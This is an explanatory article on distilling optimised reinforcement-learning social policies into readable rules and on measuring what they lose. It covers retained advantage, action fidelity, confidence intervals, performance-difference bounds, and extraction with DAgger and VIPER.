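# Distilling an Optimised Social Policy into a Simple Rule and Measuring What Is Lost

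## What is being simplified, and why?

A social simulator is a computer model of how a group of people responds to a policy. Economists and computer scientists use such models to test tax schedules, subsidies, public-health restrictions and ways of sharing a common resource before anyone adopts them. In recent years, some have used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through trial and error, to search for a good policy. The resulting policy can score well above the known alternatives, but it is usually a neural network, a calculation with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that nobody can read as a rule. Distillation is the attempt to replace that network with something short, such as a formula, a table, a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action) or a few lines of code. Anyone who does this also has to measure how much of the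 original policy's benefit the replacement keeps.

### A fund and four households

In an invented example, a village divides 100 coins among four households each year for ten years. Each household spends part of its grant on food and part on seed, and seed bought this year raises next year's harvest. The simulator is the program that computes the purchases, harvests and meals from the four grants. The planner is the part of the simulator that decides how to divide the coins.

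At the start of each year the planner receives a list of numbers, here the four latest harvests and the number of the year. That list is the situation, or in technical language the state. The action is a division of the coins, say 40, 30, 20 and 10. A policy assigns an action to every possible situation: "25 coins each, whatever happens" is a policy, and so is a network that turns five numbers into four. Each year also yields a reward, a number measuring whatever the designers want more of, which in the village is the count of meals the four households eat. The return is the total reward over the whole run. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, give the standard formal version, in which a policy π earns

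J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Here sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action at time t, and R is the reward. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, since harvests depend partly on luck.

Suppose that equal shares, the existing practice, return 2,000 meals over the ten years. If a trained network returns 2,600, its simulated advantage over this baseline is 600 meals.

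Training starts from a network whose numbers are arbitrary, so its divisions are close to random. The computer simulates ten years of village life and records each situation, division and reward. It then adjusts the network's numbers slightly, so that divisions followed by more meals than usual become more likely in similar situations and the rest become less likely, and runs another ten years. Nobody supplies the right divisions, so the adjustments are based only on the rewards. After many thousands of runs the adjustments become small, and the resulting network is the optimised policy.

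Households complicate this because they respond to the policy. If the network favours whoever had the poorest harvest, a household may gain by leaving a field unsown. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, trained a simulated US federal government, the planner, alongside simulated states during the COVID-19 pandemic. They call this a two-level learning problem because a change in the planner's policy changes the rewards that everyone else is pursuing. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the training loop used for this problem in the AI Economist, an earlier simulated economy with a tax-setting network. The planner fixes tax rates at the start of each tax period, the simulated workers act at every step in between, and both update after the run. Because each side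 has to learn while the other is changing, the workers first practise under random taxes and the planner joins later.

The households in some simulators are learners that maximise their own gain, and in others they are virtual players, which are models fitted to records of how real people behaved. *LLM Economist* (2025) puts a tax planner over a population of up to 100 language models with assigned personas. The shortcuts it lists are that workers' skills never change and that their labour responds at once within each tax year. Every simulator takes shortcuts, and training rewards a policy for exploiting them just as it does for exploiting facts about people. A gain that exists only because the simulator is wrong about the world is a model artefact.

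### Why the result is hard to check

Anyone can feed a situation into the village network and get a division back, but without a reason for it. People also can't try every case, because if harvests run from 0 to 100 sacks, the four households and ten years make more than a billion situations.

Optimised policies can be hard to interpret even when they don't use neural networks. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, point out that older methods of computing auction rules could also end in a "giant inscrutable table of numbers". Rawat observes that convergence in the macroeconomic work means that training stopped changing the policy, which doesn't prove that the policy has reached the model's equilibrium. An optimised policy may therefore include behaviour that doesn't increase the reward, so a simple rule that departs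 from it is not necessarily wrong.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that trains neural networks to set social and economic rules, including auctions, taxes and redistribution, and describes a trade-off between expressive power and transparency. In traditional simulations, modellers chose by hand how the planner's policy could vary, so the search was limited by what they could imagine. Networks can explore an almost unbounded set of policies, but their outputs are hard to interpret. Tacchetti and colleagues take this seriously because social policies gain legitimacy by being transparent. They advise researchers to pick out the problems that warrant the more complex model, and they describe the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

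The remedies in their review are partial. Some researchers published their data and code, which lets others repeat the training but leaves the network as unreadable as before. Others deliberately weakened the planner by removing its memory of earlier rounds, so that its policy became easier to describe and display. But a planner without memory cannot distinguish a household that has failed once from one that has failed five years in a row. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later planner with memory that managed a shared resource well, but whose policy "remains hard to understand or explain".

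Tacchetti and colleagues say that the trade-off between readability and performance may be fundamental, but there is some reason to doubt that its size is fixed. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) repeats an older argument that networks often perform better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If that is right, a small rule might do nearly as well once a trained network provides a target to imitate. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues turned expert networks into small programs and found that no one type of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance across tasks. They also note that there is no clear definition of an interpretable policy. A modest working standard is that a person can read the rule and work it through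 by hand.

### What a short rule is for

Suppose someone proposes giving 40 coins to the village household with the smallest harvest and 20 to each of the others. A rule this simple is useful first because people can check its causal logic. They can see that it depends on harvests and ask whether it should. A poor harvest may mean that the household lacked seed, or that its land is bad and more seed will not help.

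Trott and colleagues chose a readable form for their pandemic policies with this sort of check in mind. Each observed quantity, such as the number of infections, has a weight for each of ten levels of restriction. The weighted quantities add up to a score for each level, and a higher score makes that level more probable. After training, the weights favoured stricter measures as infections rose and looser ones as recoveries and vaccinations rose. Most people would expect this, so it is somewhat reassuring, but the weights show only what the policy responds to, not whether the response does any good.

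Public debate also needs a rule people can read. Villagers can argue that 40 coins is too many, which they couldn't do if the policy were spread across fifty thousand weights. Liu and colleagues expect readable rules to win more buy-in from the other parties. They add that designers may be able to prove guarantees of fairness or safety for such rules, and can test them rigorously before deployment.

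A rule written into law has to meet further requirements. Officials must be able to work out from the statute what to do, households must be able to check that they received what they were due, and courts must be able to decide whether an official made a mistake. Trott and colleagues treat simplicity as a condition of real-world acceptance and suggest that policy should not change too often or too dramatically, for instance by doubling tax rates. Legislators can tell from reading a written rule whether it would produce such changes.

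A short rule can also expose a model artefact. The village simulator stops after year ten, so seed bought in year ten never becomes a harvest. A well-trained network will therefore raise its return by steering the last year's coins towards households that buy food and away from those that plant. Written out, the policy reads "in the final year, favour those who do not sow", which no village would adopt. Rawat describes a similar end effect, in which simulated households spend their wealth just before the run ends, pushing interest rates up and wages down. Trott and colleagues read the weights of the policy by which their simulated states set restrictions, and found a suspicious dependence on time, with a strong shift towards looser restrictions simply as time passed. They remark that a practitioner might retrain the policy to rely less on time, or not at all. They did not show that the dependence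 was an artefact, but it would have been much harder to notice in a large network.

### Four routes to a rule

A person can study the optimised policy and write down what it seems to be doing. Koster and colleagues did this with their resource planner and produced a one-line formula, whose single exponent they tuned on virtual players. The method depends on the person's insight and is not guaranteed to find the features that matter.

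Imitation trains a second learner to copy the optimised policy. Qian and colleagues ran trained game-playing networks for 1,000 episodes per game, recorded every situation together with the network's action, and fitted trees and regression formulas to the pairs. In the village, this would mean listing many harvests and how each was divided, then searching for the small tree that best reproduces the list. But one mistake by the copy can lead to a situation the network never met, for which the list has no example. To counter this, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* uses an algorithm called DAgger, which adds situations the copy reaches to the training data.

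A designer can also fix the form of the rule in advance and let a search adjust its few numbers to maximise the return, instead of copying actions. The village might choose the rule "x coins to the poorest household, the rest in equal parts" and try every x. Trott and colleagues trained their weighted-sum policies this way and obtained federal welfare 4.7% above that of the real-world policies run in the same simulator. That figure does not measure how much welfare was lost by using a simple rule. Rawat reports work by Hinterlang and Taenzer that comes closer to measuring such a loss, because they optimised both a linear interest-rate rule and a neural network in a model fitted to US data. The linear rule cut the central bank's loss, a penalty for missing its economic targets, by more than 35% relative to standard rules and to the actual interest rate. The network cut it by 43%, so the linear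 rule achieved about four fifths of the network's improvement.

In the most recent approach, a language model writes the rule as a program or in plain sentences, then revises it based on its score in the simulator. Liu and colleagues leave one function of an auction blank for the model to fill. A hand-written repair step then corrects any draft that breaks a required property, such as giving bidders no reason to lie, but this lowers performance somewhat. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) applies the idea to dividing a public budget by residents' votes, a problem close to the village fund. Each candidate rule has a few sentences of description and a block of code, and higher-scoring candidates are more likely to be used to produce the next generation.

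Readable text can reveal why a policy works. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write programs for ten players in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. The stronger model's programs reached an efficiency (total reward per time step) of 1.79 when the only feedback was the average reward, and 2.75 when the feedback also included measures of equality and sustainability. Having too few cleaners can produce the same reward as having too many, and the extra measures distinguish the two failures. The code supports this explanation, since the better programs varied the number of cleaners with the pollution while the others fixed it.

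Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved written rules for a simulated society of six language-model agents. Their best set scored 0.556 on a stability index, compared with 0.249 for a human-written set of instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest. Agents following the best set hardly talked, with social actions falling from 62.2% of the total to 0.9%, and its top-priority rule was to deposit resources before doing anything else. The rules were selected and evaluated in the same simulator, and two of the ten runs used for the final score came from the search itself, so the result is weak evidence about any other society.

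These methods can also be combined. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched among short programs for one that stayed close to it. Of the four methods, only studying and imitating require a trained network. A rule tuned or written directly to maximise the return may therefore have no original to be compared with, unless someone trains one for the comparison.

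### Two questions about any such rule

When a rule is derived from an optimised policy, we can measure how much of the policy's simulated advantage the rule keeps and how closely its actions match the policy's. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose two households are equally poor and use coins equally well. The network may give the extra 20 coins to one household every year while the rule gives them to the other, so the return is the same even though the two never divide the coins the same way. Conversely, a rule may match the network in nine years out of ten but leave a household without seed in the year after a flood. That household may then harvest nothing for the rest of the run, which would lose most of the 600 extra meals.

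Qian and colleagues observed this split between agreement and return in LunarLander, a game of landing a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78.0% of situations but achieved only 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum, agreed with the network less often, in 73.0% of situations, but achieved 198.4% of its return, more than four times as much as the tree. The network was one of the weaker ones in the study, which left room to beat it, and a game with no population is quite different from a tax system.

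The researchers concluded that return should be the primary measure and agreement a secondary diagnostic. That ordering suits someone who wants to replace the network with the rule, but anyone using the rule to explain what the network was doing needs the agreement too, even if the rule's return is high.

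## How is the gap between a rule and an optimised policy measured?

The most useful single number is retained advantage, the share of the optimised policy's improvement over the baseline that the simple rule keeps:

retained advantage = (return of rule − return of baseline) / (return of optimised policy − return of baseline).

In the village, equal shares produce 2,000 meals over ten years and the network produces 2,600. If the rule that gives 40 coins to the poorest household and 20 to each of the others produces 2,450, it keeps 450 of the 600 extra meals, or 75%. A rule that only matches equal shares scores zero, and one that beats the network scores more than 100%.

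Subtracting the baseline matters because almost any policy earns something. Without the subtraction, the village rule would score 94%, but equal shares would score 77% without changing anything. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a decision tree to copy a network that controls a simulated running robot. The tree earned 4,014 points and the network 4,189, so the tree kept 96% of the return. The paper gives no baseline for this task, so the retained advantage is unknown. If a simple hand-written controller could already earn 3,500, the tree would have kept only 75% of the network's improvement over that controller.

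When returns are negative, a ratio of raw returns can make the worse policy look better. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) turned networks into ordered lists of if-then rules. One test task was Acrobot, in which a jointed arm must swing upright and loses a point for every step it takes. The network scored −84.3 and one of the rule lists scored −85.1. Dividing the list's return by the network's gives 101%, although the list did slightly worse.

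### Choosing the baseline

A weak baseline inflates retained advantage. In Garrido-Merchán's version of LunarLander, the network scored 221 points and the best rule list scored 155. With zero as the baseline, the list keeps 70% of the advantage. An earlier attempt at copying the network crashed the lander and scored −240 at best. With that score as the baseline, the same list keeps 86%.

For a social policy, the natural baseline is whatever would otherwise stay in force. A stricter baseline is the best simple rule that anyone already knows. Suppose the village elders already use a rule of thumb that returns 2,400 meals. Against that baseline, the new rule keeps 50 of the optimised policy's 200 extra meals, or 25%, and the villagers may reasonably question whether they needed a network. Whoever runs the comparison should choose the baseline before seeing the results, and should report the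 returns of the baseline, the new rule and the optimised policy so that readers can substitute another baseline.

The stricter baseline makes retained advantage harder to estimate precisely because it shrinks the denominator. Retained advantage is 1 − L/A, where A is the optimised policy's simulated advantage over the baseline and L is the return that the rule loses relative to the optimised policy. Suppose A is 60 and L is estimated at 4, give or take 4 because returns vary from run to run. Retained advantage then lies between 87% and 100%. If A is only 6 and L is estimated at 0.4, with the same margin of error, it lies between 27% and 160%, even if A is known exactly. If it is unclear from the runs whether A is above zero, the ratio is meaningless and only the difference in returns is worth reporting.

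### Putting an interval on the ratio

The usual way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by resampling the existing results. The analyst runs the baseline, the optimised policy and the rule on the same random seeds, so that all three face the same random events. The analyst then draws the same number of seeds from that set with replacement and recomputes the three average returns and the ratio. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. The denominator has to be recomputed each time because holding it fixed would hide the uncertainty in the simulated advantage.

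The items drawn should also be independent of each other. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (Niu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distilled the language-model traders of a simulated stock market into a small network. It drew whole clusters of trades that shared a date and a market index, because such trades tend to go the same way. In tests on artificial data with a known true ratio, its 95% intervals contained that ratio in at least 98.5% of trials, so if anything the intervals were too wide there.

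Running a policy with different simulator seeds shows how much its results vary with chance events in the simulated world, but not how much they vary between training runs. Garrido-Merchán trained fifteen networks on KeyDoor, a small grid puzzle in which an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, and deliberately stopped the training early. Rule lists copied from these networks had a typical return of 0.60, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.73. The best possible return was 0.81. Training one network and running it ten thousand times would have given a very narrow interval around that network's result.

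Researchers often report no significant difference between a rule and a network. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, because data compatible with no difference can also be compatible with a large one, especially in a small study. Garrido-Merchán's LunarLander comparison used five networks. With five pairs, its significance test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so the result could not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level, however badly the rules did. Garrido-Merchán recognised this and relied on the size of the differences instead. On Acrobot, where the rule list matched the network "within noise", the interval for the difference ran from −2.1 to +0.3 points, so the data are compatible with a loss of two points.

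Showing that two policies are about equal requires an equivalence test. The analyst sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and must reject both the hypothesis that the rule is worse by more than the margin and the hypothesis that it is better by more than the margin. Niu and colleagues compared two versions of their student this way, using a margin of 1.5 percentage points, and obtained a p-value of 0.012. For a public policy, the margin is partly a political choice, because it is the number of meals the villagers would give up for a rule they can read.

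### Counting matching actions

Action fidelity measures how closely the rule's choices follow those of the optimised policy, which the distillation literature calls the teacher. When there is a fixed menu of actions, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives the standard definition:

F = (1/|S|) Σₛ 1{ rule(s) = teacher(s) }.

S is a set of situations, and |S| is the number of situations in it. The term in the sum equals 1 if the two policies choose the same action in situation s and 0 otherwise, so F is the share of situations in which they agree.

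High agreement can be trivial if the teacher nearly always takes the same action. Qian and colleagues had to leave two games out of one comparison because the network's recorded play contained only one action. Any rule that always repeated it would have had perfect fidelity. One remedy is to report what such a constant rule would score. Another is balanced accuracy, which computes agreement separately for each action and averages the results, so a constant rule scores 50% when there are two actions.

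The definition also treats all mismatches alike. If a planner can set ten levels of restriction, choosing level 5 instead of 4 counts the same as choosing level 10. The definition is useless for the village, where it would count a mismatch if the network assigned 40.2 coins and the rule 40. For continuous actions, analysts instead measure a distance, such as the average absolute or squared difference. A convenient distance for the village is the number of coins that must move to turn one division into the other, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network's division is 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the rule's is 40, 20, 20 and 20, the distance is 10 coins.

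A small distance between a rule and the optimised policy does not guarantee that the rule performs well. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear formulas to networks that predict a quantity from data. In several cases the formula followed the network's output closely but predicted the data worse than the network, and sometimes worse than a linear formula fitted directly to the data. The part of the network's output that the formula missed was small on average but included what made the network accurate. These were prediction tasks, but the argument also applies to policies.

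Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) measure return and fidelity separately in *MoËT*. On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, plain decision trees agreed with the network 97% of the time and a more flexible kind of tree model more than 99% of the time, yet both earned the maximum return of 200. On LunarLander, the network earned 190.9 and the best of the flexible models earned over 260, though selecting the best of many trained models inflates that figure somewhat.

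### Whose situations count?

The formula for F doesn't specify which situations belong in S. The village has more than a billion possible situations, nearly all of which will never occur, so counting them equally makes little sense. A rule could agree with the network in 99% of them and disagree in every one that actually occurs. It is better to weight situations by how often they arise, but that depends on whether the network or the rule is making the decisions. A rule's mistakes can lead to situations that never arose under the network, and agreement computed from the network's records omits what the rule does in those situations.

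Garrido-Merchán's LunarLander experiment shows how large this effect can be. The first rule lists were fitted to situations the network had visited. More detailed lists agreed with the network more often in such situations, but their returns stayed between −467 and −240 and they almost never landed safely, because small errors took the lander off the network's path. When Garrido-Merchán used DAgger to add the situations that the lists themselves reached, the most detailed list earned the 155 points mentioned above. A report of action fidelity should therefore give agreement both on the states the teacher visits and on the states the rule visits.

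### Teachers that choose at random

Some optimised policies randomise. Suppose the village network gives the extra 20 coins to household A with probability 0.7 and to household B with probability 0.3. A record of its decisions contains one draw for each year. A second draw from the same network in the same situation would match the recorded one with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so it would be unfair to expect a rule to match the record 100% of the time.

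Niu and colleagues call this self-agreement the teacher's re-sampling level and propose measuring the student against it. In their market, each simulated trader writes an analysis of the day's news and then decides whether to buy or sell. They took 1,998 recorded decisions and had the teacher, a language model, make each one again 20 times. The teacher reproduced its own decisions with a balanced accuracy of 0.937 when the recorded analysis was held fixed, and 0.786 when it had to write a new analysis first. The student's balanced accuracy was 0.910 when it was given the recorded analysis and 0.725 when it had to produce its own, which is 97.1% and 92.3% of the corresponding re-sampling levels.

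These percentages are inflated, because a student that always outputs "buy" would get 53.4% and 63.6% on the same scale. Retained advantage subtracts a baseline from both numerator and denominator. Doing the same here with the 50% that a constant choice achieves lowers the two results to about 94% and 79%. Niu and colleagues warn that the ratio is a diagnostic, not a measure of accuracy.

A rule can also score above the re-sampling level. In the village, a rule that always favours household A matches the record 70% of the time, which is 121% of the network's own re-sampling level. The highest match rate a deterministic rule can achieve is the average probability of the teacher's most likely action. In the market, the student reached 96.0% and 87.4% of the estimated limit.

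A rule can agree with the teacher network more often than the network agrees with itself and still not be a faithful copy. Here the network gives household B the extra coins in three years out of ten, and the rule never does. If the randomness has a purpose, such as fairness between households, the rule and the network should be compared by the probabilities they assign to each choice. One measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In this example it is 0.3.

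Making the teacher deterministic by always taking its most likely action creates a different policy, which may have a different return. With the KeyDoor networks whose training stopped early, the final rule lists beat the randomising networks by 0.10 on average and the deterministic versions of the same networks by 0.57. Anyone reporting retained advantage therefore has to specify which version of the teacher they used for the denominator.

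### From disagreements to lost return

An exact equation connects the two measures through the one-step loss, which is the return lost by taking the rule's action once and then following the optimised policy.

The gap between the network's average return and the rule's can be split up by year by comparing eleven versions of the village's ten years. In the first version, the network decides every year. In each later version, the rule decides one more year, starting from year one, until it decides all ten. Neighbouring versions therefore differ only in who decides one year. For example, in the versions where the rule decides the first three years and the first four, the village reaches year four in the same condition. The network decides year four in one version and the rule decides it in the other, and the network decides from year five onwards in both. The difference between their average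 returns is the one-step loss in year four. The ten differences between neighbouring versions add up to the total gap.

In symbols, let π* be the optimised policy and π the rule. Let Vₜ(s) be the return still to come if π* decides from situation s at time t onwards, and let Qₜ(s, a) be the return still to come if the planner takes action a now and π* decides after that. Then

J(π*) − J(π) = Σₜ E[ Vₜ(sₜ) − Qₜ(sₜ, π(sₜ)) ],

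where the average E is over the situations that the rule brings about. The proof takes two lines. On average, Qₜ(sₜ, π(sₜ)) equals the reward in period t plus Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁). Substituting this into the sum makes every V cancel except the first, which is J(π*), and leaves the rule's rewards with a minus sign, which add up to −J(π).

This is the performance-difference identity, usually credited to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Bastani and colleagues prove the version above. If π* is the best possible policy, no one-step loss can be negative, as *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) notes for its own version. Trained networks are rarely the best possible, so a one-step loss can be negative, as it is wherever the rule's action is better than the network's.

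To estimate a one-step loss, an analyst sets the simulator to a situation reached under the rule and runs it to the end twice, once starting with the network's action and once with the rule's. Both runs follow the network's policy after that first action. The analyst repeats the pair of runs many times with matched random seeds and averages the difference in outcomes to reduce the effect of chance.

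The identity explains why action fidelity is a poor guide to return. Over 100 periods, the baseline might return 100 and the optimised policy 160. Rule A often chooses a different action from the policy, but only when the choice has little effect on return, so it can lose less return than Rule B, which differs once, when the effect is large.

| | Periods in disagreement | One-step loss in each | Total loss | Return | Retained advantage |
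|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 156 | 93% |
| Rule B | 1 | 30 | 30 | 130 | 50% |

Rule A has an action fidelity of 60% and rule B of 99%, so anyone who selected rules by counting matches would choose B.

Bastani and colleagues construct a case that proves counting can fail this way. A walker starts at position 0 in a corridor numbered from −9 to 9 and has 30 steps. A side door at −8 leads down to a prize of 30. The right-hand end of the corridor holds a prize of 29.5, and the left-hand end holds nothing. Reaching either prize or the empty end finishes the walk. The teacher walks left to −8 and goes down through the door. The only available rules are "always go left" and "always go right".

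"Always go left" agrees with the teacher at every position except −8, where it walks past the door and collects nothing. "Always go right" disagrees at all nine positions from 0 to 8 but collects 29.5. The one-step losses explain the difference. The first eight steps to the right lose nothing, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the door in time. The ninth loses 0.5, because it commits the walker to the smaller prize. The left-hand rule's one mistake, at the door, loses 30. As the corridor gets longer, that rule's share of disagreements shrinks towards zero, but it still loses everything. This result is why VIPER, the tree-extraction algorithm from the same paper, concentrates on situations where a wrong action would lose a lot. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) also weights imitation by how much each action matters.

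### A worst-case bound and an exact certificate

It would be convenient to have a guarantee that a rule which rarely disagrees can't lose much. Garrido-Merchán proves one for a deterministic teacher:

loss of return ≤ 2·Rmax·ε / (1 − γ)².

Here Rmax is the largest magnitude a single step's reward can have, ε is the share of disagreements, weighted by how often the teacher visits each situation, and γ is the discount factor. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ), every policy's return lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ). A single wrong action can therefore reduce the return by at most 2·Rmax/(1 − γ). The bound assumes this maximum loss for every disagreement, and the second factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from summing the losses over the run.

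With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the bound equals 20,000·Rmax·ε, but the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200·Rmax. The bound is therefore uninformative unless ε is below 1%, and guaranteeing a loss of at most a hundredth of that range requires an ε of at most 0.01%. In the KeyDoor puzzle, rule lists copied from fully trained networks disagreed with them 5% of the time, which gave a bound of about 994, although no policy can earn more than 1 in that game. Garrido-Merchán notes that bounds based only on disagreement can't in general avoid the squared 1/(1 − γ) factor, which fits the corridor example, where one disagreement lost the entire return.

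The replacement is a certificate that uses the actual cost of each disagreement. It starts from the performance-difference identity with the two policies exchanged:

J(π*) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d*(s) · A(s).

The sum runs over the situations where the policies disagree. d*(s) is the share of time the teacher spends in situation s, with later periods counting for less. A(s) is what the rule's user would gain by taking the teacher's action once in s and then going back to the rule. In the village example, the network now governs the early years and the rule the later ones, so the sum weights the states the network visits and values what follows under the rule. This version is as exact as the other. It also accounts for the LunarLander crashes, because a rule that performs very badly off the network's path makes A(s) very large wherever a mistake leads off that path, even if such mistakes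 are few.

To obtain the certificate, Garrido-Merchán replaces each A(s) with its absolute value, so that the sum limits the gap in either direction. KeyDoor has only 16,944 reachable situations, so a computer can solve for every quantity exactly. For the fully trained networks, the certificate and the true gap were both 0.073, while the old bound was 994. The two matched because the rule lists did at least as well as the deterministic network at every disagreement, so no losses offset the gains and taking absolute values changed nothing. For the networks that stopped training early, some disagreements helped and others hurt, so the certificate for the directly copied lists was 0.739, about twice the true gap of 0.366.

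The certificate is of limited use as a guarantee, because the equations that yield it also yield the returns of both policies, so anyone who can compute it can compute the gap directly. It is more useful for locating the source of a gap, because each term belongs to one situation that someone can look up and perhaps repair. The exact method also works only for small simulators. Garrido-Merchán puts its range at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand situations, far below the village's billion. In larger simulators, analysts have to estimate the terms from sampled runs, so the result again needs an interval.

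### What a rule can't see

Simple rules usually use fewer variables than the network, which is part of what makes them simple. Suppose the village network takes the year number as an input and the rule doesn't. In year ten the network shifts coins towards households that buy food. If the four harvests are the same in year ten as in year four, the rule must divide the coins the same way in both years, so its division differs from the network's in at least one of them.

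Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) state in *RAIL* that if two situations look identical to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, no student, however complex, can match the teacher in both. The best possible student picks the teacher's most common action across situations that look identical to it, and the remaining disagreements are unavoidable.

Even when a student can't avoid disagreeing with its teacher, it may lose less return than the disagreement suggests. In one test by Mammadov and colleagues, an agent starts at the centre of a nine-by-nine grid and has 60 moves to find a target in one of the four corners. The teacher knows which corner and walks straight there, but the student doesn't, so its first move can match the teacher's only about a quarter of the time. Students trained to imitate the teacher reached the target in 24% or 38% of runs, depending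 on the method. A student trained directly on the reward, with the same limited view, reached it every time. Visiting all four corners takes only 28 moves, so this student could search them all, with a small penalty for each extra step. The imitators couldn't learn to search from the teacher because it never had to. With the teacher's full information, they matched or came close to its performance in all the tests, which confirms that the missing information had caused the failure.

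Direct training on the limited view thus gives an estimate of how much return is lost because variables are missing, though the estimate may be too high. In another test, with a running robot whose student sees partly masked images, the teacher earned 2,187 and direct training earned 1,824, an estimated loss of 363 points. But a student trained with Mammadov and colleagues' method, which restricts the teacher during its own training to information the student can recover, earned 2,510 from the same masked images. The student therefore did not need the hidden information to match the teacher, and direct training had failed to find the better policy.

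The students in these tests were networks, but the same comparison can split the loss of a short rule into two parts. The village could train a second network that sees only the variables in the rule. Suppose this network yields 2,540 meals, the full network 2,600 and the rule 2,450. Then missing information accounts for at most 60 of the 150 lost meals, and the villagers could recover at least 90 by using the same variables in a longer rule, if they are willing to read one.

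## How is a decision tree extracted from a trained policy?

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which an analyst fits the tree to records of what the optimised policy did in each situation.

A standard program for fitting the tree is CART. It tries every question of the form "is this variable above that number?" and keeps the one that sorts the records most cleanly by action. A common measure of cleanness is the Gini index,

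G = 1 − Σₐ pₐ²,

where pₐ is the share of a group's records that have action a. G is 0 when all the records in a group have the same action, and 0.5 when two actions are equally common. CART picks the question that gives the two resulting groups the lowest average G, weighted by their size. It then does the same within each group until the tree reaches its size limit.

In an invented simulator, a planner decides every week whether a town should restrict gatherings or stay open. A week of opening raises infections by half, and a week of restrictions cuts them by a third. The optimised policy restricts whenever there are at least 20 infections. In the recorded runs, infections alternate between 16, when the policy opens, and 24, when it restricts. The two actions are equally common, so G starts at 0.5. Splitting on "are there at least 20 infections?" reduces G to 0. Splitting on "did infections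 rise last week?" also reduces it to 0, because every rise in these records ended at 24 and every fall at 16. CART scores the two questions equally and could select either, so suppose it selects the one about rising infections.

### How one mistake leads to others

The resulting tree restricts after infections rise and otherwise opens, which matches the policy in every recorded week. Suppose the tree is now in charge, and one week chance keeps infections at 24 despite the restrictions. The tree opens because infections haven't risen, whereas the policy would have restricted again. Infections then rise to 36, a number that never occurred in the records. The tree correctly restricts, and infections fall to 24. Because they have fallen, the tree opens, and they go back to 36. The town alternates between 24 and 36 infections for the rest of the run, although a second week of restrictions would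 have brought infections down to 16.

The tree agreed with the policy in 100% of the recorded weeks, but after its first mistake it agreed in only half. That mistake led to situations in which asking whether infections are rising is no longer a good substitute for asking how many there are. Recording more runs of the policy would help only if they happened to include a week like the one in which the tree made its first mistake.

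### Letting the tree act

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, begins with plain imitation. In each later round, the analyst runs the simulator with the current tree choosing the actions, and records the action the teacher would have chosen in every situation the tree reached. The analyst then adds these records to the earlier ones and uses CART to fit a new tree to all of them.

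In the town, this adds weeks with 24 infections after a fall and weeks with 36 after a rise, all labelled "restrict". The question about rising infections now misclassifies the weeks after a fall, while the question about 20 infections still sorts every record correctly, so CART chooses the right question.

DAgger needs a teacher that can give a decision for any situation, so the teacher can be a trained network but not a file of officials' past decisions. The network's decisions may be poor in situations that were rare in its training, and the tree will copy them anyway.

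Kohler and colleagues compared the two methods on simple control tasks and simulated robots, and DAgger's students scored higher on average in both. But a rule that is too coarse performs poorly even when it is extracted with DAgger. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, Garrido-Merchán used DAgger to extract a list of nine rules that push the cart towards the side the pole is tipping to. The list agreed with the network in about 90% of test situations but scored only about 210 points, compared with the network's 490. With finer thresholds and about 34 rules, the score rose to 473.

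### VIPER, line by line

DAgger weights every record equally, so a tree of limited size may use its questions on choices that hardly matter. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to focus the tree on choices where a mistake would greatly reduce the return. VIPER needs the simulator, the teacher and the teacher's Q-values, which estimate the return still to come after each possible action. The analyst also chooses the number of rounds, N, and the number of runs in each round, M.

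1. Start with an empty collection of records and with the teacher in charge.
2. Run the simulator M times. The teacher is in charge in the first round, and the latest tree in every round after that.
3. Ask the teacher for its action in every situation reached, and add the answers to the collection.
4. Give each record the weight w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), which is the teacher's expected return minus the return after the worst available action.
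5. Draw a new set of records from the collection, with each record's chance of selection proportional to its weight.
6. Fit a tree to the drawn records with CART.
7. Go back to step 2 until there are N trees, then test them all and keep the best.

The weight is the largest one-step loss that a wrong action could cause in that situation. CART works unchanged when records are drawn by weight, because a record with weight 40 turns up about twenty times as often as one with weight 2. The test at the end is needed because a later tree isn't always better than an earlier one.

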